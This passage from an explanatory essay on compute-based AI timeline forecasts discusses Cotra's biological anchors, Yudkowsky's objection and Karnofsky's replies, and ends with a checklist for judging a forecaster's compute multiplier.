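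| 5 orders of magnitude | 9.0 years | 5.7 years | 4.9 years |

The middle column uses more recent hardware data. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs grow at the same rate and algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year.

An M of 900 needs nine times the 1e26 FLOP that developers have already used. Effective compute would grow ninefold in 1.7 years at the slowest rate and 11 months at the fastest. If the penalty for missing inheritance were 30,000 instead of 300, the wait would be 3.6 years longer at the slowest rate and 1.9 years longer at the fastest.

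The formula doesn't work for the two lower estimates. Developers passed 6e23 FLOP between GPT-3 in 2020 and PaLM in 2022, so if M is 0.6 or 0.01, enough computation has been available for years, and the date depends on when somebody finds the method. The formula gives a date five to nine years earlier for an M of 0.01 than for an M of 900, but the actual date could be later with the lower value if the method is hard to find and existing methods don't work.

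Developers need only one of these routes to succeed. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes this reasoning to Yudkowsky, who expected an early date because either deep learning would pay off quickly or something else would replace it. If scaling up existing methods has a 50% chance of success by 2030 and a new algorithm has an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 60%, whereas averaging them would give 35%.

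Growth in effective compute won't stay constant either. In a simple version of Davidson's model, it grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by 0.4 once the largest training run can't use a bigger share of the world's AI chips. At these rates, closing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years. Modeling investment more carefully raises this to 12 years, and allowing AI to automate some of the research and the wider economy lowers it to five.

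Cotra's own alternative settings gave an even wider spread. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her median date was 2090 with conservative assumptions, 2050 with her best guesses and 2040 with aggressive ones. Yet her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider typical. One reason, as Hobbhahn had pointed out, was that she used single values for how fast chip prices fell and algorithms improved. A forecaster who puts a wide distribution on M but fixed numbers on these rates will make the same mistake.

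### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky rejects the whole method, arguing that brains and machines use computation too differently for one to predict the other. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks comparing operations makes no more sense, and that people find it convincing only because they know less about how brains use computation than about how brains use energy.

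Yudkowsky points to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 1e13 operations a second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed well before 2010, but general AI didn't follow. Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of that knowledge. Moravec could plot only the available computing power.

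Yudkowsky also tests Cotra's assumption that progress in algorithms halves the computation needed for a task every two to three years by applying it to the past. He says it implies that the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 champion, though researchers in 2006 were only beginning to train networks several layers deep. Many old methods would have failed with any realistic amount of computation, and the same could be true of current methods for some abilities.

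Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's estimates work as a soft upper bound. If brute force would succeed with a certain amount of computation, somebody will probably succeed by the time that amount is affordable, whether by brute force or by a more efficient method. He would also take forecasts based on watts seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, if it had reached insect-like abilities at insect-like power, and if there were no better measure. He thinks computation comes much closer to meeting these conditions. He also wouldn't bet on software more than 100 times as efficient as the brain arriving in the coming decades, which amounts to doubting an M below 0.01.

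In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky concedes that Cotra's model treats computation as the only major obstacle, and that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI the way it describes. He uses the model to support loose estimates, such as at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060.

Yudkowsky had already objected that a bound is valid only if the method behind it would work at all, and he suspected that the gains from scaling up GPT-3's design would level off not far above GPT-3's abilities. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design would probably work. Progress since then favours Karnofsky, though developers also changed the method. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* argues that letting models reason at length before answering was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.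 Its evidence is that GPT-5 improved greatly on GPT-4 with at most about ten times the training computation, while earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the last. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the same change was too small to count as a new paradigm.

An upper bound provides a little information. Suppose a forecaster knew only that 1e26 FLOP had not been enough and that the evolution anchor's 1e41 would be. If the forecaster spread the probability evenly over the 15 orders of magnitude between them, each would get about 7%. If the bound were 1e60, the computation needed to simulate evolution atom by atom, each would get about 3%. Lowering the bound from 1e60 to 1e41 roughly doubles the probability that the next tenfold increase in computation will succeed, but it doesn't establish whether M is 1,000 or a million.

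Yudkowsky's objection therefore holds for a factor that comes only from biology, including Cotra's factor of a thousand. It is much weaker against an M that a forecaster has measured from training runs and applies to similar methods a few years later, because the forecaster is then comparing machines with machines and using the brain only as the unit of measurement.

### A checklist for someone else's multiplier

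1. **Competence.** Find out what the machine must be able to do, and at what age a person can do it. An M for passing exams doesn't apply to learning a trade.
2. **Year.** Check which year's algorithms the M describes. If it already assumes future improvements, the forecast shouldn't add them again.
3. **Baseline.** Recalculate the requirement with a brain of 1e13 and of 1e17 FLOP/s. The answer shouldn't change if M came from a training run, but it will if M came from an argument about brains.
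4. **Data or computation.** If the evidence is that machines need more examples, look for an estimate of how much computation they use on each one. Without it, the evidence doesn't give an M.
5. **Overlap.** List what each factor is supposed to explain. If the factors for the data gap multiply to more than the gap that anyone has observed, at least one of them is too large or counted twice.
6. **Coverage.** See whether the total includes reinforcement learning, teacher models and failed experiments, and whether the forecast compares it with a budget that covers the same things.
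7. **Existing models.** Compare the requirement with training runs that have already happened. If it is below 1e26 FLOP, ask what is still missing and why anyone should expect it by the forecast date.
8. **Sensitivity.** Change M by a factor of 1,000 and the growth rate from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold. If the stated range of dates hardly moves, the forecast depends on something other than M.
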